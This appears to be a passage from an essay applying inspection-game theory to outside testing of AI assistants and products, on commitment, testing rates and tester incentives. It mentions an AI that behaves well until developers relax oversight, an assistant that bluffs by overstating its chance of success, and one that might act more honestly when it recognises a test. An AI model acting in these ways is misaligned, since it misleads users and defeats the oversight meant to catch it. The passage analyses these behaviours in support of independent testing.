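Neither *Trust or Check?* nor *The Confidence Game* includes outside testers, who could change the outcome in several ways. The simplest is to make checking easier. If reading a published test result lowers a user's payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, and the result is as good as a check of their own, the share of unsafe products in the simple game falls from 5% to 0.5%.

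A tester can also promise to keep checking. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership, where the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. In the simple game, if a tester committed to checking 21% of products, makers who cut safety would lose 1.05 on average and save only 1, so they would stop. The 21% rate is barely higher than the 20% that users already check in equilibrium, but the tester keeps checking after finding nothing wrong, when an individual user would see no point in it. If a test costs the same as a user's check, the testing costs 0.21 per product, whereas each user would otherwise lose 1 on average.

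The promise to test has to be believable. Von Stengel has shown that in a game with a limited number of inspections, commitment can keep the other side within the law only while inspections remain. Testing a product only once, before release, would leave its maker free to misbehave afterwards, much like the exploiter in Perret and colleagues' model, who behaves well until the other player stops checking. They compare this exploiter to an AI system that seems to share human goals until its developers relax their oversight. A tester should therefore announce how often it will test, but not when, and should test the version the public uses.

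Outside tests would also help with distrust that persists because nobody sees results. A sceptical user could learn how an assistant performs without risking her own work. Testers can also distinguish bluffing from bad luck, which a user who has seen only one failure can't. If a tester gave the model from Arghal and colleagues' experiment 1,000 tasks, half of them hard, it would claim an 85% chance of success on about 770 and succeed on only about 60% of those. If the 85% claim were accurate, chance would rarely move the success rate more than three percentage points from it.

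If users saw that result before they delegated, the maker would lose business by bluffing, and honest reporting might become worthwhile. This would recover more than a sophisticated user could alone, because the reports would become more informative. It would work only for the kinds of task the tester had tried, and only if the assistant couldn't recognise a test and report more honestly during it.

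Testers need the right incentives too. A tester paid only for catching unsafe makers would earn less as makers improved, and would then test less, as users do in the simple game. A tester that depended on makers for income might prefer not to find anything. Both problems could be avoided by paying testers a fixed fee, from a fund that makers can't withdraw, to test at an announced rate.
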